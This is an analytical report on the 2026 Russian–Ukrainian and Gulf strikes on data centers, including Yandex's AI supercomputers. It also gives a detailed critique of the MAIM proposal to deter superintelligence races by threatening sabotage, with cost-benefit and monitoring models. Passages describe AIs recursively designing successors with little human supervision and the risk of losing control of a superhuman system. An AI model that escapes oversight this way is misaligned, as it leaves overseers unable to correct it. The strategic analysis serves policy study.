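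Rezaei's October threat is harder to judge. It applies only if intense fighting returns, so a lull would not prove that it worked. It gives the UAE a reason to urge Washington to show restraint, since Iran could retaliate for an American attack by striking Emirati data centers. It also gives the UAE a reason to finish its air defenses first.

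## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centers in 2026

Retaliation for data center strikes was much more open between Russia and Ukraine than in the Gulf. Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September 2026. About three weeks later Ukraine began hitting Russian ones, and its president called this a response in kind. Two of the data centers Ukraine targeted housed the supercomputers on which Yandex trains its language models.

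### The sequence of strikes

*The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental damage of wars, cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022. Russia's strikes in September 2026 were more frequent and mainly hit private internet providers and hosting companies in Kyiv. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) lists most of these attacks, and ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) gives the dates of the main Ukrainian strikes.

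| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 18 | Russia | De Novo data center in Kyiv | Russian state media predict harm to Ukrainian intelligence work |
| September 23–26 | Russia | Sites used by at least seven internet and hosting companies | Internet problems for about 100,000 households, and one data center destroyed |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex in Sasovo | Complete shutdown |
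| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex in Kaluga | Part of the site disabled |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex in Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank site under construction in Balakovo | Damage undisclosed |
| October 16 | Ukraine | Yandex in Vladimir again | Damage unclear |
| October 18 | Ukraine | VKontakte in St. Petersburg | Damage undisclosed |
| October 19 | Russia | Datagroup data center | Damaged beyond repair |
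| December 2 | Russia | Regional data center in Dnipro | Russia claims a hit |

The first entry comes from Sputnik's *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), and the last from the Russian Defense Ministry, as quoted in Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026). The table is incomplete because Russia reported other strikes in October in less detail.

Ukraine recovered from many of the September strikes quickly. The provider UTELS restored service to most of its customers within about two hours, while another temporarily lost nearly half its network, according to Antoniuk's *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (2026). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Cosmonova had to shut down a data center, interrupting several television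 channels, but that Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites.

Several people died in a Russian attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district on September 25, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Datagroup and Cosmonova said none of their employees were hurt, so the victims were probably people who lived or worked nearby.

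### What Russia was trying to hit

Russia says the data centers served Ukraine's military. Российская газета's *Цифровой фронт* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, claims that those in Kyiv worked as a single center for combat command and cybersecurity. But Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said that the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks.

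Both could be partly right, because a commercial data center can carry some military traffic that the army reroutes after a strike. But the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, gives a more convincing explanation of the campaign as a whole. According to NV's summary, ISW thinks Russia wanted to damage Ukraine's economy and was looking for new ways to do so because its ground offensives had failed. Russia was also attacking ports, railways and warehouses at the time, which fits that explanation.

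Russia could not easily have knocked all of Ukraine offline, because the country has thousands of internet providers. An expert quoted in *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (Myronyshena, 2026) thinks Russia would have to strike a hundred sites continuously to be effective.

### Why Russia lost more

Ukraine hit fewer sites than Russia but caused much wider disruption. On the first day of its strikes, users lost access to Yandex's file storage and email, and services such as the classified-ads site Avito, Russian Railways and T-Bank had problems, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Courts reportedly postponed hearings. Later strikes disrupted payments and banking, and parts of the infrastructure were still recovering more than a week after the first attack.

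*Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, attributes the difference to where each country keeps its data. In 2022 Ukraine moved its core government systems to American cloud providers. Russian law requires companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia, and sanctions make foreign services hard to use. As a result, much of the Russian economy came to depend on Yandex and a few other companies. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six large data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days. Yandex's backup plan, like the one for Amazon's sites in the Gulf, was designed for accidents and did not cope well with deliberate attacks.

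The disruption also reached countries outside the war. Taxi and food-delivery apps failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and there were similar reports from Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. There is no sign that this drew any of them into the conflict.

The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) says the sites hit by October 12, which were only the three Yandex sites, made up about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. That is hard to reconcile with DIESL's figure of 4.2 gigawatts for the whole country. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) cites a claim by the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point that the largest Yandex site has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Even if all three were that size, they would total 189 megawatts, or 4.5 percent of DIESL's figure. The 11 percent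 figure probably excludes crypto mining facilities, which account for a large share of Russia's capacity and can't host banks or government services.

Estimates of the time needed to repair the buildings range from up to six months, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, to the "months, if not years" that ABC News attributes to most experts. But most services were running again by November 11, partly because Yandex had moved work to other companies' data centers. By then it had also restored about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and said that the rest was permanently lost. Yandex keeps copies of files in several data centers, but customers who rent virtual machines have to arrange their own backups, so some of the lost data probably belonged to customers who hadn't.

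### What happened to Russia's AI

Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). All three run on Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations article says Russia could not easily replace them.

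In an early assessment in mid-October, computing specialists interviewed by the outlet T-invariant thought that all three machines had probably suffered serious damage, because the cooling systems draw in outside air and could have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the chips years. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which republished the article, warned that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

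On October 26 Yandex said that none of the supercomputers had been damaged and that it had moved them to safer places. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) calls this the company's first comment on them since the strikes. Yandex has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, and no outsider is known to have inspected the machines. But its account is more likely than the specialists', because they were guessing from the design of the buildings, while Yandex had just taken its computers out of them. Its account would become less likely if the machines don't return to service.

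On this account, the strikes mainly delayed Russia's AI work. The supercomputers were still not running on October 26. If they stopped when their data centers did, the two from Sasovo had by then been idle for at least 18 days and the one from Vladimir for at least 15. No public report identifies a trained model or research project that Yandex permanently lost. The activist Mikhail Klimarev told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race", but he said this before Yandex announced that the machines had survived.

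The Sberbank site could matter more in the long run, because the bank is one of Russia's main AI developers and was building an AI hub there. Outsiders do not know how much damage the strike did, so they cannot say how much it delayed the hub.

A claim about propaganda is even less certain. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy suggested that the Yandex strikes had reduced the activity of automated accounts (bots) on social media. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed this. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the strategist O'Brien (2026) also thinks that such attacks can affect information warfare. A drop in bot traffic after the strikes would not be enough to show such an effect, since the operators might have rented servers elsewhere or paused for other reasons. The social media companies would have to trace the missing accounts to the damaged data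 centers.

### Retaliation in kind

*Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that Zelenskyy threatened to hit Russian data centers if Russia kept hitting Ukraine's. The threat did not deter Russia, and he carried it out. He said "We always respond in kind" after the first Yandex strike.

Retaliation in kind has an advantage over other replies because the opponent can see exactly what it is for, and therefore what might make it stop. The damage does not have to be equal, and here it clearly wasn't. Tetiana Trach of the ISW told Myronyshena that Russia's data centers looked more vulnerable than Ukraine's, but that Moscow seemed willing to accept the risk.

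One possible reason Russia continued its strikes is that it had little to gain from stopping. Stopping made sense only if Ukraine would stop its own strikes in return, and Moscow could reasonably doubt that it would. Ukraine was already attacking Russian refineries and online retailers' warehouses to damage the economy, and Yandex turned out to be an excellent target for the same purpose. An offer to stop retaliating is less convincing when the retaliation also works well as a military campaign.

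A Russian pro-war commentator quoted by Myronyshena says both countries had treated data centers as an informal red line until Putin crossed it and freed Ukraine to do the same. If he is right, the restraint lasted more than four years of war. Russia's missile attacks of 2022 are evidence against his claim, though he may have meant only commercial data centers. The two countries may also have held back because neither thought such strikes were worth the weapons, or because Ukraine lacked enough long-range drones.

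### Whether Russia held back

Ukraine's strikes did not stop Russia from attacking data centers. The day after drones hit VKontakte's data center, a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Datagroup site so thoroughly that the company gave it up, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). The Russian campaign was still going on in December, as the strike on Dnipro shows.

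It is less clear whether Russia hit back harder than before. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counts six strikes on five data centers in the Defense Ministry's October reports. That is fewer than the companies hit in a few days of September, though the two counts use different methods, and Sputnik doesn't say how many of the October strikes came after October 8. The targets did spread from Kyiv to Odesa, Mykolaiv and later Dnipro. Russia also used a ballistic missile on October 19, whereas reports of the September attacks on data centers mostly mention drones. The choice of missile may have had nothing to do with Yandex, since Ukraine was short of the interceptors that stop ballistic missiles.

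The exchange was vertical escalation because both sides began striking a kind of target that at least some participants had considered off limits. It did not necessarily make the war more violent overall. A drone sent to a data center cannot also hit a refinery or a power station, and nobody has shown that either side launched more weapons because of the new targets. The strike on Sasovo injured no one. Before the first Yandex site burned, Russia had already been bombing Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine had already caused a fuel crisis in Russia.

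The clearest hint of wider conflict came on October 18, when someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius. Lithuania is a NATO member, and its prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the attackers were more likely targeting equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, than the data center itself. If Russia was behind the attempt, it was horizontal escalation, but it had little to do with the exchange over Yandex.

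No public report mentions a truce for data centers. American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators were preparing new peace talks in early November, and a general ceasefire would also cover data centers. A narrower deal is conceivable. Russia and Ukraine agreed in March 2025 to pause strikes on energy sites for 30 days, although each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. A truce on data centers would be easier in one respect, because both sides can see when a data center stops working. But Ukraine would be giving up the more damaging campaign and would presumably want something in return.

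### Russia's precautions and the value of another strike

Russia responded at home by trying to make its computing harder to disable. These precautions affect a future attacker's incentives differently, and one may make some strikes more attractive.

On November 2 Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for the state. If a government commission claims it, the owners must make it available within 24 hours. A strike would then disrupt government services less, but Russia has little computing capacity to spare. Nearly 90 percent of available cloud capacity was already in use, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026).

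Suppose that Russia has 100 units of capacity, of which 90 are busy, and that strikes destroy 11 units. They displace about ten units of work, and the surviving 89 units have about nine free, so nearly all of the work can move. But if the decree makes owners keep a tenth of the surviving capacity empty for the state, that takes up all nine free units. Displaced private customers would then have nowhere to go unless the government released its reserve. This example is too generous in assuming that any work can run anywhere. Still, the decree would make strikes less useful against the Russian state and more useful against the economy, which has been Ukraine's main target.

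The Digital Development Ministry has also recommended building data centers underground or hiding them from the air, with drone defenses and reinforced structures. *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* (Heins, 2026) describes three levels of protection, the highest for sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. A strike on a buried data center is less likely to succeed and would need heavier weapons than the drones that shut down Sasovo, but the power lines and cooling equipment would still be partly exposed.

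But construction takes years, which gives the attacker a reason to strike before it is finished. Protecting the most important sites first may also redirect drones to ordinary companies' data centers. The governor of the Siberian region of Kemerovo suggested using old open-pit mines as sites. Kemerovo is about 3,000 kilometers east of Moscow, and that distance would probably protect the sites better than the pit walls, since drones can still attack from above.

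Some Russian companies are looking for data center capacity abroad, mainly in Kazakhstan. Some have begun moving services there, while others only want backups. Either step makes a strike inside Russia less valuable, and Ukraine could not bomb the new sites without attacking a neutral country. The move reverses years of Russian policy, and the law on personal data will limit how much companies can move. Companies that leave become dependent on a foreign government, which might cut them off under Western pressure.

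Yandex took the quickest precaution by moving its supercomputers. According to a source quoted in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), the three machines do not depend on one another. The company could therefore put each in a different place without slowing any of them down. An attacker would first have to find them, and a successful strike would destroy only one. Separating machines would be less useful to a developer that trains its models on a single enormous cluster, as leading American companies do.

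### How far the case applies to an AI race

Like Iran's strikes in the Gulf, the exchange took place during a war, so it can't show whether such attacks would start one. It does suggest that once one side in a war hits data centers, the other will probably do the same if it can.

Russia is also a poor proxy for the United States or China. A university close to the Kremlin estimates that the country is as much as three to five years behind them in AI, and its AI industry was short of chips and electricity before the strikes began. The Council on Foreign Relations article expects the strikes to have a minimal effect on the global race. Ukraine was retaliating and putting pressure on the Russian economy, and it never said that it was trying to stop Russia from building dangerous AI. The supercomputers happened to be in the same buildings as the taxi app's servers.

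Russia lost three data centers belonging to Yandex, its leading technology company, including the two that housed Yandex's AI supercomputers, and responded with conventional rather than nuclear weapons. This counts against the idea that any attack on a nuclear power's AI must lead to catastrophe. But the Kremlin had little reason to think the country's survival was at stake. Only about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector websites and email domains that DIESL examined depend directly on Yandex, and Russia had already absorbed attacks on its oil refineries without using nuclear weapons. A government that expected its AI to decide the balance of power might respond with less restraint.

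## The proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, three Americans proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to attack data centers. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that makes a bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should deter it from trying. Iran and Ukraine did not have this aim when they attacked data centers.

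### What the proposal contains

MAIM starts from the fear that a single state will get superintelligence and either use it against the others or lose control of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. It adds that American promises to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

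Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help. Thousands of AIs would design their own successors at machine speed, so a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. People would also supervise the systems least when they were changing fastest, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to be alarmed.

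Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a ladder of attacks, from espionage up to bombing and wider hostilities. The steps also serve as warnings, and the early ones give the project's owner a chance to back down, provided the owner recognizes them as sabotage.

The original paper also includes measures to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell one another which projects they consider intolerable and clarify the order of their responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Companies would build large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Inspectors, perhaps assisted by AI, would help governments distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data center that runs chatbots. States would also deliberately leave some of their most valuable technology vulnerable enough for rivals to disrupt their AI projects.

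Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this claim by arguing that AI projects are fragile, because data centers give off too much heat to be buried easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The strikes of 2026 support part of this argument, since a few drones were enough to shut down data centers in the Gulf and in Russia.

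Being able to sabotage a project isn't enough to deter it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why nobody has gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage rival AI projects. Some sabotage might have gone unnoticed, but a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that the American or Chinese government thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

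Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper blurs a prediction with a recommendation. A commenter defending the paper below their article separates the two, treating it as a fact that states can spy on and cripple one another's large AI projects, and as a recommendation that this should remain so. On this reading, the opportunity for sabotage that MAIM describes already exists, but the deterrence still has to be built.

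### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return, but the two arrangements work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival finds too dangerous |
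| What the response is for | Punishing the attacker | Stopping the project |
| What the deterred state has to believe | That enough enemy weapons would survive its attack | That sabotage would probably succeed |
| What a quiet day looks like | Nobody attacks | Nobody builds superintelligence, or somebody is secretly sabotaging those who try |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, missiles that the victim can see coming, and certainty about who fired them. They think MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. It also does not depend on attribution, because a government that expects sabotage has the same reason to hold back whoever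 the saboteur might be. They add that MAIM would have to last only some years, until states could move to a regime that they could verify better, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to work for generations.

The reply is right about what deters the owner of a project, but it covers less of what happens after an attack. Attribution matters again at that point, because a government that can't tell who ruined its training run may retaliate against the wrong country.

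Mazarr's objection goes deeper. In his view, peace held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM turns striking first into a policy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast in mathematical form. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *A* to carry out and has a chance *p* of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *N*. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

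[*A* + (1 − *p*)*N*] / *p*.

With *A* = 1 and *N* = 100, an attacker needs a prize worth about 12 if the chance of success is 90 percent, and 910 if it is 10 percent. Hiding missiles in submarines lowers the attacker's chance of success, *p*, which makes waiting safe for both sides. Waiting is not safe in the model's AI race, because the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate. MAIM gives the follower a way to act before the leader finishes, but the follower has to act in time and on incomplete information.

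### When a strike would pay

A government that is considering sabotage can expect to gain from it if

*q* × *e* × *D* > *C* + *r* × *R*.

On the left, *q* is the chance that the rival's project would bring dominance, *e* is the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *D* is the loss the government fears if sabotage fails. On the right, *C* is the cost of the attack, *r* is the chance of retaliation, and *R* is the harm retaliation would do. The numbers in the table are invented. In every row *q* is 0.3, *C* is 1 and *R* is 50.

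| Attack | Expected loss avoided | Expected price | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike: *e* = 0.5, *D* = 100, *r* = 0.2 | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| The same, but retaliation is likelier: *r* = 0.4 | 15 | 21 | No |
| The same as the first, but dominance is less harmful: *D* = 50 | 7.5 | 11 | No |
| Quiet sabotage: *e* = 0.2, *D* = 100, *r* = 0.05 | 6 | 3.5 | Yes |

The open strike in the first two rows stops being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation reaches 28 percent. No government can estimate that chance to within ten percentage points, so two sensible advisers could disagree about whether to bomb the same project's data center. Raising the stakes for both sides barely changes the threshold, which rises only to 29 percent if *D* and *R* both double.

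Secret sabotage can be worthwhile even when an open strike isn't. This matches MIRI's tabletop exercises, in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued, but more slowly. MIRI admits the sample is limited, but it had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

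Analysts disagree about how much a government should fear a rival's dominance. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't let anyone safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because a disarming strike would be hugely complicated and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep weapons off networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race is still very hard to invade or coerce. *D* is then much smaller than MAIM assumes, and the third row of the table applies.

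Fearon argues convincingly about what a cautious leader would attempt, but a frightened rival may not trust the leader to be cautious. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Leaders can also worry too little. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may also underestimate the danger of an AI that nobody controls.

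A state that fears sabotage can try to change each part of the calculation, roughly as Mueller's three strategies do. Protecting data centers lowers *e*. Threatening retaliation raises *r* or *R*. Reassuring the rival lowers *q* or *D*. *Demonstrating Restraint*, for example, recommends that the United States bind itself not to trample its adversaries if it gains a decisive lead. It would be hard to make such commitments believable to a rival already sure of American intentions, but they should work better on one that was uncertain.

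If an attack costs almost nothing to attempt and carries almost no risk of retaliation, a rival may keep trying even when protections make the chance of success tiny. This is a particular problem with cyberattacks and bribery, which can cost far less than the projects they threaten.

The calculation also suggests that building data centers in remote places might well make strikes more common. A strike that kills nobody is less likely to bring retaliation, so moving a data center out of a city might lower *r* from 0.4 to 0.2, which would make the strike worthwhile with the numbers above. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of putting likely targets near civilians to make the threat of retaliation more believable. Remote siting is still clearly better for the people who would otherwise live next door, and it makes any given strike less likely to start a war.

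### Where to draw the red line

A threat has to tell the other side what not to do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would draw the line at an intelligence recursion.

MIRI raises several problems with that line. It comes very late, because by then the rival already has systems that can improve themselves. Developers also approach it gradually, since AI already helps with AI research and each new model helps a little more, so there may be no day on which the other side can say the line has been crossed. A company can get closer without intending to, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Even the developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after the main training run.

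Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

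These comparisons show that a vague threat can work. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, and they might not notice a company replacing its last few human researchers. There would also be no court to decide whether a laboratory had automated too much, as there is to decide what "reasonable" means. Vagueness about the response is less of a problem than vagueness about the act that would trigger it, and Hendrycks and Khoja mostly defend vagueness about the response.

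Barnett and Scher define breakout time as how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to detect the attempt and respond within that time. Suppose spies need two months to notice the attempt, leaders need one month to agree on what it means, and sabotage takes another month to prepare, for a total of four months. A breakout time of six months would leave the rival two months to spare, but if it were three months, the rival would have to attack before it was sure.

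MIRI would move the line back to something easier to see, such as the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing capacity in data centers. This would solve much of the problem, but most governments would now refuse it because they would have to give up or delay many of the benefits of AI and threaten one another over facilities used mostly for harmless work.

Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently treat training an AI as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance the aggressive act and sabotage self-defense. They expect norms to shift as governments grasp what is at stake, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The self-defense argument is weaker legally. According to Mueller, striking an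 enemy who is about to attack may be legal, but a preventive war usually isn't.

### What rivals can see

A government can only deter what it can detect. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why detection would be hard:

- Chips and data centers are visible, but better algorithms are not. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because it needed much less computing than they expected.
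- A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories at many sites do the work, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying on a project to monitor it looks the same as spying to steal from it, and each side has reason to spread false information about its own progress.

Even good monitoring would produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and monitoring flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the rest. It would then flag 40 dangerous projects and 95 that are not dangerous.

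| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, or about 30 percent. Ten dangerous projects escape notice altogether.

If every dangerous project would bring its owner dominance, a government that knows only that monitoring has flagged a project should put *q* at about 0.3, the value in the table of attacks. At a 20 percent chance of retaliation, the calculation favors an open strike, although seven in ten such strikes would hit a harmless project. The strike would still be consistent with the government's own preferences, because it fears dominance so much that it accepts many attacks on harmless projects to avoid missing a few dangerous ones.

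Inspection could help a lot. Suppose inspectors give each flagged project a second test, as accurate as the first and with independent errors. They would confirm 32 of the 40 dangerous projects and wrongly confirm about ten of the 95 harmless ones, so roughly 77 percent of the confirmed alarms would be true. The chance that a cleared project is dangerous falls to about 9 percent, and an open strike on it is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 7 percent. Most harmless projects would therefore be much safer from attack. But inspectors would also clear eight dangerous projects. Together with the ten that monitoring never flagged, 18 of the 50 dangerous projects would go ahead unopposed.

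Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM at least offers a way to improve visibility, because the threat of sabotage gives rivals leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a credible threat to get them. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary data centers or even targets unrelated to AI. MIRI finds no precedent for such coercion and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

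Hendrycks and Khoja don't resolve the circularity, though it may be less complete than MIRI suggests. States can already find the largest data centers, so they would not need inside knowledge to threaten any very large one that is closed to inspectors, but they would be threatening to bomb buildings without knowing what was in them.

Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who also studied attitudes to cyberattacks, sees a different remedy. She argues that the long, ambiguous period before very capable AI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. But racing governments seldom choose to be open, and knowing more about what AI can do would not show a government whether its rival was about to use it.

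### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, replied to the original paper within weeks. Mazarr writes in a summary of the reply that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects lesser attacks to cause only delay. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved copy, and malware that destroys hardware would probably not reach every machine before somebody turned off the power. Stuxnet damaged only about a ninth of Iran's centrifuges, and Yandex says its supercomputers survived the strikes on their data centers.

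Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that even an effective threat would deter. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on. Suppose a project is worth 100 to its owner and costs 10. If a rival is certain to attack and has an even chance of stopping the project, the owner still expects to gain 50 − 10 = 40 by going ahead. Quitting is better only when the chance of being stopped exceeds 90 percent.

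An even chance of success was also enough to make the open strike worthwhile in the earlier calculation. Over a wide range of success rates, therefore, the rival gains by attacking and the owner gains by continuing anyway. In that range, the threat adds sabotage to the race without preventing the project.

To deter the owner, the rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, as the highest steps of MAIM do. That would be deterrence by punishment instead of denial. Strategists usually regard punishment as more dangerous, and here it would mean risking a general war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim can make threats too. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the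 risk of a nuclear response.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The threats would force the state to spend money on protection, leaving less for research. Threatening sabotage specifically in response to a recursion would push the state toward less risky methods. If it ignored every warning and hardened its project, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

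This is a reasonable case that sabotage is useful, but that is a weaker claim than saying the threat of sabotage deters. MIRI notes, in MAIM's favor, that leaders often dislike large gambles, so a government might abandon a project with a high chance of failure even if the expected gain was positive. Whether that is enough depends on how long an attack would set a project back.

The dispute over distillation suggests that a rival might also prefer copying a competitor's AI to destroying it. The comment defending the original paper counts stealing model weights as a kind of maiming. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them.

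### More than two rivals

Most of the argument about MAIM concerns only the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja say little about other states. They favor talks among several governments, and they worry that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading countries' models. They don't explain how MAIM would work with many saboteurs.

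More observers would catch more dangerous projects but would also raise more false alarms about harmless ones. Suppose five governments monitor every project separately, each as accurately as in the example above, and their errors are independent. All five would miss a dangerous project only about three times in 10,000. But each harmless project would have a 41 percent chance of alarming at least one government, which could then attack even if the other four saw no danger.

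Blame for sabotage would also be harder to assign among five rivals than between two, because the victim would no longer have one obvious suspect. A small state could damage an American project, and Washington might blame Beijing. More parties would have to sign any agreement on red lines, and the weakest would have the least to lose from breaking it. This objection has been answered less thoroughly than the others.

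### Whether the standoff would hold

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other's AI "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's account of how this balance might break down, one government expects its rival to attack if the rival believes that government is close to superintelligence, so it decides it had better attack first. The rival can follow the same reasoning, which gives it a further reason to hurry and makes the crisis unstable.

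Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence creates these pressures and that MAIM only tries to manage them. States racing without agreed steps or inspections would have the same fears and fewer ways to calm them. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence also has the advantage of slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. So the objection shows that a MAIM standoff could be unstable even if everyone in it behaved rationally, but not that MAIM is worse than what would happen without it.

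The proposal's greatest weakness may be that sabotage becomes harder over time. Barnett and Scher point out that each act of sabotage uses up a method and teaches the victim to defend against it, so the supply of methods might eventually run out. They also find that AI companies would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on the work and disrupt it. Nobody knows how to keep security within that narrow range, and a company that can keep out Chinese intelligence has strong commercial reasons to do so.

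Governments that have suffered attacks on data centers have sought to make them less vulnerable. Russia recommended building underground, and the UAE is reportedly planning to spread its AI campus over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defenders closed off hacking and other sabotage first, only missiles would be left as a threat. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and launching an open military attack, without the intermediate steps that MAIM relies on to prevent a war.

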